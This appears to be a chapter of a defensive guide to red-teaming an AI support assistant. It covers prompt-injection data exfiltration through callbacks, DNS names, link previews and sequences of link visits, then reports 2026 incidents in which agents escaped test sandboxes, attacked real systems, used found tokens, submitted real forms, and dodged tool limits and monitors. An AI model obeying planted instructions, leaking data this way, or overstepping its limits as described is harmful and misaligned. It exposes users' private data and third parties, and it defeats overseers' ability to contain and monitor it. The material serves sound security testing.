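Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. In a demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results and asked whether the data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT answered that it hadn't, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. The answer was based on the false assumption that ChatGPT's code environment couldn't send data out. OpenAI finished fixing the fault on 20 February 2026.

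Data can also leave without a tool call. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that an embedded image or a link preview may load in the background. If the support assistant's reply includes an image whose address contains the marker, the employee's browser sends the marker as soon as it displays the reply. The collector records this request, which does not appear in the tool log.

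In *Silent Egress* (egress is outgoing network traffic), Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often such leaks leave no sign in the reply. They ran a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, on their own machines, put an invented secret in its prompt and let it make web requests. In every run, a user asked for a summary of a web page. The application fetched the page and added its text to the prompt, including an instruction to send the secret to the researchers' collector. The researchers varied where the instruction appeared (four places, such as the title or the body), whether the page loaded directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

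The collector recorded a request in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%, though the paper's abstract gives the rate as about 0.89. In 95% of the successful attacks the reply looked harmless, so someone checking only replies would have missed them. In another 120 runs, which used harmless pages, nothing reached the collector.

Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker. They put the secret in the prompt from the start, included little in the developer's instructions besides the tool format, and tested only one small model. The 88% therefore doesn't show how often a current product would leak. The 95% probably applies better to current products, since tool calls don't normally appear in a reply, whichever model makes them.

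### From a planted address to a log entry

*Introducing Burp Collaborator* (Stuttard, 2015) presented a callback collector for testing ordinary websites, which works with PortSwigger's web testing program, Burp Suite. Interactsh, a later open-source alternative, can imitate web, mail and DNS servers (Ice3man, *Interactsh*).

Before a program can open a web address, it has to use DNS, the domain name system, to look up the numerical address behind the name. The owner of a domain can run the name server that gives the final answer for every name in that domain.

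Suppose the testers own a domain used only for this purpose. Before attempt 212, they generate a random subdomain and record it in their registry with the attempt number, the ticket and the marker. They then submit a ticket to shop B asking the assistant to open an address at that subdomain with the kettle's order reference attached. Shop B's manager tells the assistant to deal with the open tickets.

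If the attack works, the assistant's web tool looks up the random name. Nobody has used that name before, so no server along the way has a stored answer, and the lookup reaches the testers' name server, which logs the time. The tool then opens the address, and the testers' web server logs the time and the full address, including the reference. The random name identifies attempt 212, and the reference identifies the row in B's price list.

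Each attempt needs a different name. Kettle (2017), in *Cracking The Lens*, first put one fixed address into all the traffic from a browser, and so many callbacks arrived that it was hard to tell which website had caused which. Some came three minutes later, some after several hours, and in one case they came every 24 hours. Kettle then wrote a tool that added a unique identifier to each address and matched the callbacks automatically. According to ProjectDiscovery's *Interactsh Server*, interactsh uses 33 characters for this by default, with 20 for an ID that matches callbacks to the tester and 13 for a one-time code.

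Testers can't use the sender's network address to match a request to a step of the attack. In the ChatGPT demonstration by Yang and colleagues, the three requests in the published log arrived within five seconds from three different addresses in Microsoft's cloud. The researchers used the requested page to match each request to its step.

Promptfoo automates the whole sequence with web pages it generates. According to Promptfoo's *Indirect Web Pwn Strategy*, a prompt asks the agent to visit and summarise one of these pages. Hidden instructions on the page point to a second address, which Promptfoo's server tracks. The test fails if that address receives any request.

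### What each kind of callback proves

Callbacks differ in strength, and testers can report the grade along with the result.

| What the collector recorded | What it proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A DNS lookup of the attempt's unique name | Some program processed the address | Whether the assistant was involved, and whether anything else happened |
| A web request without a marker | Some program opened the address | Whether the attack caused it, and whether private text left by another route |
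| A web request carrying the marker | Text from the marked document left the application | Which component sent it |

Experts disagree about how much a lookup alone proves. Stuttard considered it enough to report an issue, and for some conventional attacks it is, because the lookup can happen only if the attacker's code has run. Trail of Bits' *Burp Collaborator*, part of the security firm's testing handbook, usually treats a lookup as a reason to investigate further. The second view suits LLM applications better, because mail filters, browsers and chat programs can also cause lookups when they process the links in a ticket. Stuttard took a lookup with no web request after it as a strong sign that the network blocks outgoing web requests.

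Lookups are also hard to count. The ISP Column's *DNS Query Duplication* (2026) examined 146 million names, each created for a single use by a single person. Within one day, servers had received more than one lookup for 38% of them. Almost half of the repeats came within a hundredth of a second, with small peaks after 6, 12 and 18 hours. APNIC's *DNS Zombies* (2016) found that about a quarter of 44 billion lookups were for names more than an hour old, compared with 0.08% of web requests. A late lookup may therefore be a repeat of an earlier one. Because each attempt has its own name, a repeat can't be matched to the wrong attempt, but it can make one event look like several.

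A DNS lookup can be strong evidence if the name being looked up contains the marker. Check Point Research found a fault that let an attack send data out of ChatGPT's code environment by writing it into the names it looked up. The environment blocked ordinary internet connections but still allowed DNS lookups. A 16-character marker easily fits in a name. Testers should ignore case when they search for it, because some DNS servers change the capitalization.

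Promptfoo fails any agent that opens the tracked address, whether or not it sends private data. This is a reasonable way to detect that an agent has obeyed a stranger's instruction, but testers need to find the marker in the request before they report a data leak. Promptfoo also records what came with each request, so testers can grade the failures afterwards.

### Callbacks that the attack did not cause

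Link previews are a common cause of confusion about what triggered a callback. Chat services such as Slack and Telegram may fetch a linked page to show its title and picture. If the planted ticket appears in a Slack channel, the preview can trigger a callback before the assistant has read anything.

Link previews can also leak data. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw was vulnerable to this under its default settings for Telegram. A planted instruction could make the agent write a link with private data in the address, and Telegram's preview then sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking. So testers shouldn't discard every request from a preview program. A request for the exact address they planted is probably noise, but if the address now includes a marker, something with access to the price list must have added it.

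Security scanners open links to check for malware, sometimes long after a message arrives. APNIC noticed DNS servers that looked up huge numbers of old names but almost no new ones. One, at the security firm Team Cymru, had made 7 current lookups and 573 million old ones. APNIC suspected such firms collect the addresses people visit and check them later. Scanners also monitor the public logs of new website certificates. A wildcard certificate, which covers every name in a domain, keeps the names of individual attempts out of those logs.

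To make pages open faster, a browser may also look up the domain names in a page's links before anyone clicks them (prefetching). An employee could therefore trigger a lookup just by viewing the planted ticket.

Testers can measure this background before the attack by submitting a ticket that contains a fresh address but no instruction, leaving it where staff and filters will process it, and checking which requests arrive. Then they have the assistant handle the same sort of ticket. Lan and colleagues' 120 harmless runs served the same purpose and produced no callbacks, but their sealed laboratory probably had none of the filters and chat services that surround a real support desk, so testers shouldn't expect the same result.

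The timestamps also help, because a request that arrives before the assistant has fetched the ticket can't have been caused by the assistant. Many programs, including Slack's preview program, also send their name in a request header, though any program can send a false one.

### Why silence means little without a positive control

If 200 attempts produce no callbacks, the model may have resisted every attack, but a firewall may have blocked the requests, or the testers may have mistyped a setting on their name server.

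Some firewalls block the known domains of PortSwigger's public Collaborator server, so attacks go unrecorded. PortSwigger regularly adds new domains for this reason. A criminal using an unfamiliar domain might get through the same firewall.

Some AI products block the unique addresses that a collector relies on. OpenAI lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already found that exact address in public. For any other address, the agent has to look elsewhere or the user gets a warning first. A random address generated for a single test attempt can't be in the crawler's index, so the collector may record no request even if the model tries to open the address.

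That lack of callbacks is a good sign for fresh addresses, but an attacker could use ones the crawler has already indexed. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an agent could still leak short pieces of text to a site with 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, through the pages it visits. To test for this, testers would have to publish fixed pages and wait for the crawler to find them. Because attempts would share these pages, they would no longer have unique names and would have to run one at a time.

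Other leaks arrive late, because a planted instruction may do nothing until a scheduled job reads the ticket. Stuttard gave the example of a tester who reopens a project the next day and finds new callbacks, each traceable to the original request. If the support software sends a weekly summary, the collector needs to run for more than a week after the last attempt.

A collector also records only what reaches its own domain. If the attack makes the assistant put the price list in a shared document or an email, the collector's log stays empty. The tool log covers some of these cases, so comparing the two is useful. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), a study of malicious tool servers, counted 2,113 cases as vulnerable. Both the tool log and the collector confirmed 742 of them, only the collector confirmed 13, and the rest depended on the tool log. The study also counted cases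 in which the agent had only read a planted file, so the rest were not all leaks that the collector missed.

To rule out the innocent explanations, the testers trigger a harmless request. They put a link to a control address in an ordinary test document and have an employee ask the assistant to open the link. If the request reaches the collector, the route works. If it doesn't, someone tries the same address from a phone outside the company's network. A callback from the phone shows that the collector works and that something on the application's side is blocking the request.

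The control has to take the same route as the attack. As Embrace The Red understands ChatGPT's rules, an address that the user types counts as safe for that conversation. A control typed into the chat could therefore succeed even if the product blocked every address in a planted document. The web tool, the code environment and the employee's browser each need their own control. The testers repeat the controls at the end, in case a firewall started blocking the domain during the test.

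Promptfoo can also lose its tracking, for example if a page's identifiers are missing. It then has a model grade the agent's reply. Promptfoo's *Data Exfiltration Plugin* warns that unavailable tracking "is not evidence that the agent is secure". Testers should report these model-graded results separately, because a model that reads only the reply could miss most silent leaks.

### Leaks spread over several requests

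In half of Lan and colleagues' runs, the instruction told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each one separately. This reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisably sensitive data from 96.7% to 26.3%.

This doesn't mean splitting made the secret 73% safer. The paper's detailed results show that at least one request reached the collector in about 99% of runs with a whole secret and 77% of runs with a split one. Splitting made the attack less reliable because the agent had more steps to get wrong. But in most of the split runs that contacted the collector, the first request didn't count as a leak.

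The paper's figures for the first three requests conflict with its own definition. By that definition, a run counts if any of those requests contains sensitive data, so the share can't be lower than for the first request alone. But for split secrets, the reported figure drops from 26.3% for the first request to 15.8% for the first three. Either the calculation or the definition must be wrong, but the error doesn't affect the basic lesson that one request can look innocent.

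If a marker is split across requests in a simple way, testers can still find it by collecting all the requests that share an attempt's unique name and joining the pieces in order before they search. The order matters because scattered fragments can match a marker by chance.

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a hole that Ayush Paul found in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages, which came to light in July 2026. The tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't have it build a new address out of private data. But it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul made a site that led Claude through a series of links, and Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem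 internally, and has since fixed it by stopping the tool from following such links.

In an attack like this, each request goes to a page that the attacker prepared in advance, and the order of the visits spells out the marker, so no single request needs to contain it. If a test site offers one link for each hexadecimal digit, a 16-character marker takes 16 visits, each of which looks like ordinary browsing. Testers who read only the requests with long or strange endings would miss the leak, so they have to translate the whole sequence of visits back into characters before searching for the marker.

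The path may also be incomplete. Embrace The Red notes that requests can arrive out of order and that browsers store pages they have already loaded. If a marker repeats a digit and both occurrences lead to the same page, the second visit may never reach the log. Testers can avoid this by giving each position in the marker its own set of pages. They can also configure the site's server to mark every page as one browsers shouldn't store.

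### Keeping the collector from becoming a leak

If an attack in the live service picks up a real shopper's address instead of a marker, the collector will hold private data on a server that is open to the whole internet.

Testers who run their own collector can decide what happens to that data. To run interactsh, they need a domain and a small rented server. The domain should be separate from the company's main one, partly because interactsh has an optional feature that lets anyone run code in a visitor's browser under the collector's domain. The feature is off by default, and ProjectDiscovery recommends using an isolated domain if it is turned on.

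The safest collector compares each incoming value with fingerprints of the registered markers, saves only the time, the attempt and the marker's registry number, and discards everything else, including the request body. The testers also have to switch off the web server's ordinary access log, which normally stores full URLs and would keep data the collector had discarded.

Testers who discard this much can miss a leak, because an encoded or split marker won't match and nobody can search the request again later. In a staging copy, where every record is invented, they can keep whole requests in encrypted storage until they finish the analysis. In the live service, they can keep only the matches, plus the time and length of anything unrecognised. If those entries suggest a split or encoded leak, the testers can repeat the attack in staging.

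Encryption protects web requests on the way to the collector, but DNS servers run by other companies have to read any data in a DNS name to look the name up, and they may keep it. APNIC found that 1% of lookups were for names created more than 83 days earlier. Deleting the collector's records doesn't remove any copies on those servers, so attacks that put data into names belong in staging with invented data.

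The collector also needs an alarm for real data. Before it discards a request, it can check for patterns that no invented record contains, such as a working card number or an email address outside the test domains. A match should stop the remaining attempts, make the collector refuse further requests and alert the shop's privacy officer. By then the data has already left the application, so the alarm can only prevent further exposures.

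| Collector | Who holds the data | What it stores | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burp Collaborator, public server | PortSwigger | Minimal details in an encrypted database, until the tester retrieves them or a time limit passes | Some firewalls block its domains |
| Burp Collaborator, private server | The testers | Minimal details, in memory only | Requires a paid licence, and a domain and certificate for full use |
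| interactsh, self-hosted | The testers | Encrypted records in memory, which the tester's own computer decrypts | Testers must maintain the domain and server |
| Promptfoo's tracking | Promptfoo | Query parameters, request bodies and headers | Needs Promptfoo's cloud service and tracks only web requests |

PortSwigger designed its public server to reveal little. PortSwigger's *Burp Collaborator data security* explains that each copy of Burp creates a random secret and derives its callback identifiers from it, so only that copy can retrieve the results. The server doesn't hold the original attack, but it occasionally receives application data, such as the contents of an email. However, if one message contains identifiers from two users, both can read it. The support assistant writes emails that quote tickets, so an attacker who got an identifier into a ticket might be able to read the resulting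 email. PortSwigger recommends a private server to prevent this.

Promptfoo's service takes less work, but it captures more of each request and sends it to an outside company. That company may change, since OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into its own platform for business agents. A company that tests with invented data may not mind, but one that tests its live service should find out who can read the captured requests and how long they are kept before it sends the first attack.

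## Preventing forbidden actions: instructions or technical barriers

A callback collector can show that an attack made the support assistant send data out, but it can't stop the assistant from refunding a real order or emailing a real shopper. To prevent this, testers can forbid such actions in the rules of engagement for people and in the prompt for any AI agent that takes part. Or they can make the actions impossible, for example by cutting the connection to the payment company.

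Instructions take almost no effort to write, while technical barriers take work to build and may keep testers from seeing what an attack would have achieved. In 2026, several tests of AI models reached real organisations, and the reports on those tests describe failures of both instructions and barriers.

### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented target and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the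 outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look. In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in Irregular's exercises.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way.

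OpenAI blocked direct internet access from its test environment, but its models got out through a previously unknown flaw in internal software (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before announcing this, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model left its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

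Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases, several from everyday tasks on ordinary websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the details. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to fill in a form and stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would come first. An unreleased model was given a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form instead.

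In another evaluation, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content but did not mention forms, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The police system marked the tip as spam. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The department processed none of them.

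### How well instructions work

A clear prohibition can greatly reduce forbidden actions. Anthropic replayed moments from the incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked the company with the matching name, and changed what the model could read. Without changes, the model acted against the real site in about 69% of replays, counting those in which it only read pages or data. Adding a record showing that the company was long established barely changed the rate (67%), since the model had already recognised the company as real. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

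Those percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If there were 48, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. That rate may be tolerable for reading a public page, but not for paying out real refunds over thousands of attempts.

A prohibition works only if the model can tell when it applies. Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the last step but misjudged which step was last. Whoever writes the instructions also has to anticipate every harmful action, and nobody thought of forms when writing them for the evaluation that led to the police tip.

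A false statement about the environment may do more harm than no instruction. Mythos 5's prompt had told it there was no internet before it came across real systems. Anthropic found that the model at first reasoned correctly that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided that the setting was staged, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026. Anthropic originally put most of the blame on the false statement and the open connection. Its September assessment put more of the blame on the model, because Mythos 5 kept attacking in replays that made the internet look more real and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

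Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the limits stated in the task. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

These rates are probably too high, because another model ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often people give models impossible tasks in ordinary use. The models took severe actions only in runs where they had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The experiment is still evidence against relying on a written limit alone, since every severe action broke one.

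### What carries over to a customer application

Most of these tests were of attacking agents, not customer applications. The operators had asked the agents to break into something, given them hours to do it and switched off the filters that normally block such work. The support assistant is asked to answer tickets, which doesn't require finding a way out of its environment. Neither the 82% nor AISI's 10 runs in 122 measures how often it would misbehave. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing.

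But these set-up mistakes could happen in any test. People wrongly believed a connection was closed, made up a name that already belonged to somebody, or set up a practice form that didn't load. The October cases also involved filling in forms and looking things up on a map, which are much closer to a support assistant's work than hacking is. Some testers also use an AI agent to write the planted tickets and adapt them after each failure. That agent is an attacker with an open-ended goal, so the evidence from the cybersecurity tests applies directly to it.

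Instructions are also an unreliable safeguard for the assistant itself, because a prompt injection test is meant to make the model disregard them. If the attack works, a line in the prompt forbidding real refunds fails along with the other instructions. Adding that line changes the application too, so the results might not apply to the version that shoppers use.

It therefore makes sense to instruct the human testers and the attacking agent, and to put barriers around the assistant's tools. The attacking agent needs barriers too. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports Anthropic's view that training models to behave well may not be enough without restricted access and continuous monitoring.

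### Anthropic's requirements for its partners

In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, listed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The practices don't apply to customers who use its ordinary models, so a company testing a support assistant doesn't have to follow them, though most would still be useful to it.

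| What Anthropic requires | An equivalent for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| An isolated environment with no internet by default, and a connection only to the model's API (the interface through which software sends it prompts) | A staging copy that can reach only the model provider, the test mail server and the callback collector |
| API keys outside the environment | A gateway that adds the key to each request on its way out |
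| A check of the configuration before every evaluation | A script that tries each barrier before every session |
| An attempt by the tested model to escape, under close supervision and without internet access | A trial in which the attacking agent looks for a way out of the staging copy |
| Confirmation that the task is solvable | An ordinary ticket that the assistant can complete with all the barriers in place |
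| Targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, phrased as instructions | A prompt that tells the attacking agent to contact nobody outside the two invented shops |
| Live monitoring of reasoning, actions and network traffic, which alerts a person and ends a run that breaks the limits | A program that watches the tool and network logs and can switch off the assistant's tools |

Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network and leaves the connection open, the statement that the model has no access becomes false, and the model may take a real website for part of the simulation. An instruction not to access the internet still applies.

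The requirement that tasks be solvable exists because agents have looked for other routes when a target was offline or a challenge couldn't be completed. In several of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But some agents crossed the limits even when they had everything they needed.

A broken tool could lead a support assistant to the same kind of workaround as the failed practice form did. If the imitation refund tool always returns an error, the assistant might instead issue a voucher through a tool that nobody has replaced with an imitation. Testers can catch this by running a few ordinary tickets first and reading every tool call, including those unrelated to the planned attack.

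When Anthropic allows an exception to the rule against internet access, it works with the partner to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its stated limits.

### Deletion, refunds, messages and private data

The simplest barrier against deletion is an account that can't delete anything. But if the live assistant's account has permission to delete, removing that permission hides a fault that the testers want to report. They can record the permission first, since reading an account's settings requires no attack. In the live service, a database rule can then refuse and log every deletion from the test account. In a disposable tenant, the assistant can keep its permission and delete anything, because the testers can restore the snapshot they took at the start.

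A snapshot is a barrier only if it can be restored, so testers should restore it once before the first attack. They should also keep it where the assistant's account can't reach it, or an attack could delete both the shop and the snapshot. Restoring the shop doesn't undo deletions that have spread to other systems. For example, if a shopper disappears from the shop, the support software might send a deletion request to a mailing service, whose record would stay deleted after the restore. Testers can prevent this by replacing the connection to the mailing service with a stub that only records the requests.

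Many payment companies offer a test mode that checks and answers refund requests much as the live system does but moves no money. The key the software sends usually determines the mode, so one live key in the wrong settings file would make every later refund real, and nothing in the assistant's behaviour would show it. A script can prevent this by starting the session only if the key is on a list of permitted test keys.

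Test mode covers only the payment. The shop's own software may still email a confirmation, change the stock count and pass the refund on to the accounting system. Before sending an attack, the testers have to follow one harmless refund through these steps and block any that reach a real person or ledger.

Testers sometimes need the live payment connection, for example because they suspect a fault in its settings. They can then link the invented shop to an empty payment account. An empty account doesn't always limit refunds, because some payment companies let the balance go below zero and collect the difference from the shop's bank. Before the test, the testers should find out whether their company does this and ask it to refuse any refund larger than the balance. They can check that it does by trying to refund an order they paid for themselves.

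Messages need more than one barrier because an attacker can choose the recipient. Recording stubs, like the sinks in the OpenClaw lab, catch the message before it leaves. Reserved addresses limit the damage if somebody forgets a stub. Internet standards set aside domain endings such as .test and .invalid that nobody can register, so an email to an invented shopper at one of these can't reach a stranger's inbox. A phone number made up at random may well belong to someone, so testers can use numbers reserved for fiction, such as 555-0100 to 555-0199 in the United States.

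Using reserved addresses in the test data doesn't stop the assistant from emailing real people whose addresses come from elsewhere. It could find an address on a web page or guess the address of a real company's press office. To keep such messages from reaching anyone, testers can use a mail server that accepts every message but delivers only to their own mailboxes. Unlike a stub, this server also lets them prove that a message was delivered to the invented attacker.

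Invented names need the same care as addresses. Irregular had invented a company for its exercise without intending to involve a real one. Before naming shop B's kettle supplier, testers can search for the name and either check that nobody owns the matching domain or register it themselves. Otherwise an assistant with a web tool might look up the supplier and contact a real business.

The only dependable way to protect private data is to keep it out of the assistant's reach, and using invented tickets in the two shops isn't enough. The assistant's account might also open an old export of real orders, a shared mailbox or a log folder used by both staging and the live service. Testers can log in with the assistant's credentials, list everything the account can open, and count the records that don't appear in their own registry. That count should be zero before a test begins in staging. Testers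 can't guarantee this in the live service, so they need a rule that stops the test there at the first real record.

### Closing the network and keeping keys outside it

Default-deny egress blocks all outgoing network traffic except to the few destinations on an allowlist. A list of forbidden websites can't contain an attack, because it can't include every server an attacker might use. The default-deny rule has to cover DNS lookups too, since they can carry data out.

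Even a very short allowlist can include a vulnerable service. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's environment allowed only the installation of software packages, through an internal server that fetched them from outside and kept copies. The models exploited a flaw in that server, then moved through OpenAI's research systems until they reached a machine with internet access.

So for each destination on the list, testers need to know what it can reach in turn. A package server needs some route to the internet to fetch new packages. It is safer to install everything the application needs beforehand and take the package server off the list. AISI's agents had internet access for a similar purpose, and AISI now requires its staff to justify such access each time. The barrier itself may have faults, like any other system, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists regular automated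 security testing among the company's remedies.

Limits inside a tool are weaker than limits on the network. Search Engine Journal describes how several Claude models used free URL shorteners to get around limits on URL length in some of Anthropic's page-fetching tools. The link-following trick that Willison described got around a stricter rule in Claude's web tool. Both rules applied to the address in the tool call. A default-deny firewall would have refused the connection to the shortener, regardless of URL length, because the shortener wasn't on its list of allowed hosts.

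A firewall does not, however, block the web search and page fetching that some model providers run on their own servers. The test environment connects only to the provider, which the allowlist permits, while the provider's tool opens pages anywhere on the internet. Testers who want a sealed environment have to switch these tools off in their requests to the model and confirm that an attempt to use one fails.

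Keys belong outside the environment because an agent may use any key it can read. According to Mint, Mythos 5 was trying to use a local government's property map to work out where a photograph had been taken, but it had only a limited ability to click through web pages. Without being asked to look for access tokens, it found some in the website's settings file and took the map data straight from the server.

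In the support assistant's test, a gateway outside the environment can hold the keys for the model provider, the payment company and the mail server. The software sends its requests to the gateway without a key, and the gateway adds the right one and forwards them. An attack may still cause the assistant to request a refund, but it can't make the assistant reveal the keys, because the assistant never has them. The gateway can also enforce the allowlist and keep a log that the assistant can't edit.

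All of this depends on settings that someone might change without telling the testers. Anthropic acknowledges that a careful check of every route to the internet would have helped reveal the open connection sooner. For the support assistant, a short script can run inside the environment before each session. It tries to open a website that isn't on the allowlist, look up an unlisted name and connect to the live database, and all three attempts should fail. Then it sends one harmless message through each stub and issues one refund in test mode, which should succeed and appear in the logs. If any result is wrong, the session doesn't start.

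### Watching the run and stopping it

Without live monitoring, an accident can go on for a long time. AISI's agents acted from 25 July until 28 July, when the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team was using general network monitoring, not a monitor built for the evaluation. Once alerted, staff ended every run within an hour. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, more than two months after Haiku 4.5 sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

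In August, Anthropic described a classifier, a program that labels a model's actions as acceptable or suspicious as they happen. When it flags an attempt to break out or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Search Engine Journal reports that by October the company had tested its blocking measures on the newly reported cases, and they had stopped every one. That is encouraging, but a monitor is likely to do better on known cases than on new ones.

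A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One that Anthropic used to review finished runs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the setting as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the same monitor would probably have missed another of the incidents if the model hadn't identified the harm in writing. Testers can get the benefit of both approaches by running the monitor once with the reasoning and once without.

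The support assistant is easier to monitor than a hacking agent because it has few tools and should use them on only two shops. Ordinary code can check every tool call against the lists of invented orders, accounts and mailboxes. A hostile ticket could mislead a monitoring model that reads it, but its wording can't change whether two account numbers match.

The code also needs to end the test when a barrier fails, for example when an email to a stranger gets past the stub meant to catch it, because every further attempt puts someone at risk. If the stub catches the email, testers can record a finding and carry on.

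| Stop condition | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A connection succeeds to a destination that isn't on the allowlist | The network seal is open |
| A prompt, reply or log contains a record that isn't in the registry | The assistant may have reached a real person's data |
| The balance of a live payment account changes | A refund has bypassed test mode |
| A tool log stops growing while the assistant is still working | Nobody can tell what the attacks are doing |
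| Someone outside the test reports a strange message | A route exists that the testers didn't know about |

The first four can trigger the stop automatically. For the last, the shop's staff need to know whom to ring.

An off switch may not work if it hasn't been tested. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. Since it could no longer solve the task, it issued the command to abort, but the evaluation software was misconfigured and the command failed. The model tried to abort seven more times, but between those attempts it kept looking for other routes and broke into a third party's system. The run ended only when the model had used up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes, so spending caps are useful as a last resort but slow to take effect.

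The support assistant can keep acting after the chat window is closed, because it may already have queued ten emails and scheduled a report for midnight. An effective emergency stop switch revokes the assistant's credentials at the gateway, pauses the queues and blocks all outgoing traffic, while leaving the logs running. The testers can rehearse by having the assistant send a harmless message to a stub every second, pressing the switch, and checking the log to see how many messages followed. If there were 20, a real emergency could also involve 20 more emails or refunds after the switch is pressed, and the testers can decide whether that is acceptable.

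### Recording what a barrier blocks

Supporters of live testing rightly point out that barriers leave part of an attack untested. If a stub intercepts a refund, the test can't show whether the real refund system would have rejected the request, or whether the model would have gone on to do something worse once the money had moved.

Testers can recover much of this information by recording the attempted call and its arguments, such as the order number, amount and card for a refund, or the recipient and full text for an email. The log should also include the time, account and attempt number, so that testers can trace the call to the ticket that caused it. When a web request is blocked, the firewall usually records only the destination if the request is encrypted, but the marker may be at the end of the address. Testers therefore have to get the full address from the tool log or from a proxy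 they control.

The recorded call shows what action the model attempted. To find out whether the real refund system would have accepted it, the testers can send the same call, with the same permissions, to that system in a disposable tenant and in test mode. The stub should also apply the real tool's input checks. Otherwise it might accept a refund for an order that doesn't exist, and the testers would count an attack as successful when it couldn't work against a real shop.

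How the barrier responds affects the rest of the run. Anthropic replayed its first three incidents with auto mode, a filter in its coding product that denies risky actions and tells the model why. After a denial, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, which were denied again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, and an unreleased research model only rarely tried to continue. A visible refusal can therefore prompt extra attempts or end an attack that would otherwise have continued. Anthropic ran only a few replays, so they don't show how common either reaction is.

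A stub avoids the problem by returning a plausible confirmation. The shop's other records then have to match it, so that the order still shows as refunded when the assistant looks it up again. In a disposable tenant, the testers can let the software update its own records and replace only the final connection to the payment company. The assistant then sees the same confirmation and order history as after a real refund, and the testers can watch what it does next.

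Even a complete log may not show whether an attack took effect. A spam filter might have dropped the email to the attacker, or someone at the payment company might have queried the refund. Testers can avoid overclaiming by recording separately whether the model made the call, whether the permissions allowed it and whether the effect took place. The shop can act on the first two findings without proof of the third. If a planted ticket can get the assistant to request a refund for a stranger's order, and the refund system accepts the request, the assistant's account has too many permissions.

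## How many attempts, how fast and at what cost

If a planted ticket gets the support assistant to refund a stranger's order even once, that proves the fault exists, but a failed attempt doesn't rule it out, because the same ticket might work the next time. Testers need many attempts to find rare faults, and each one costs money and puts load on services that real shops may be using. A small budget limits both the bill and the load, but testers may then miss the fault.

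### What a run without successes proves

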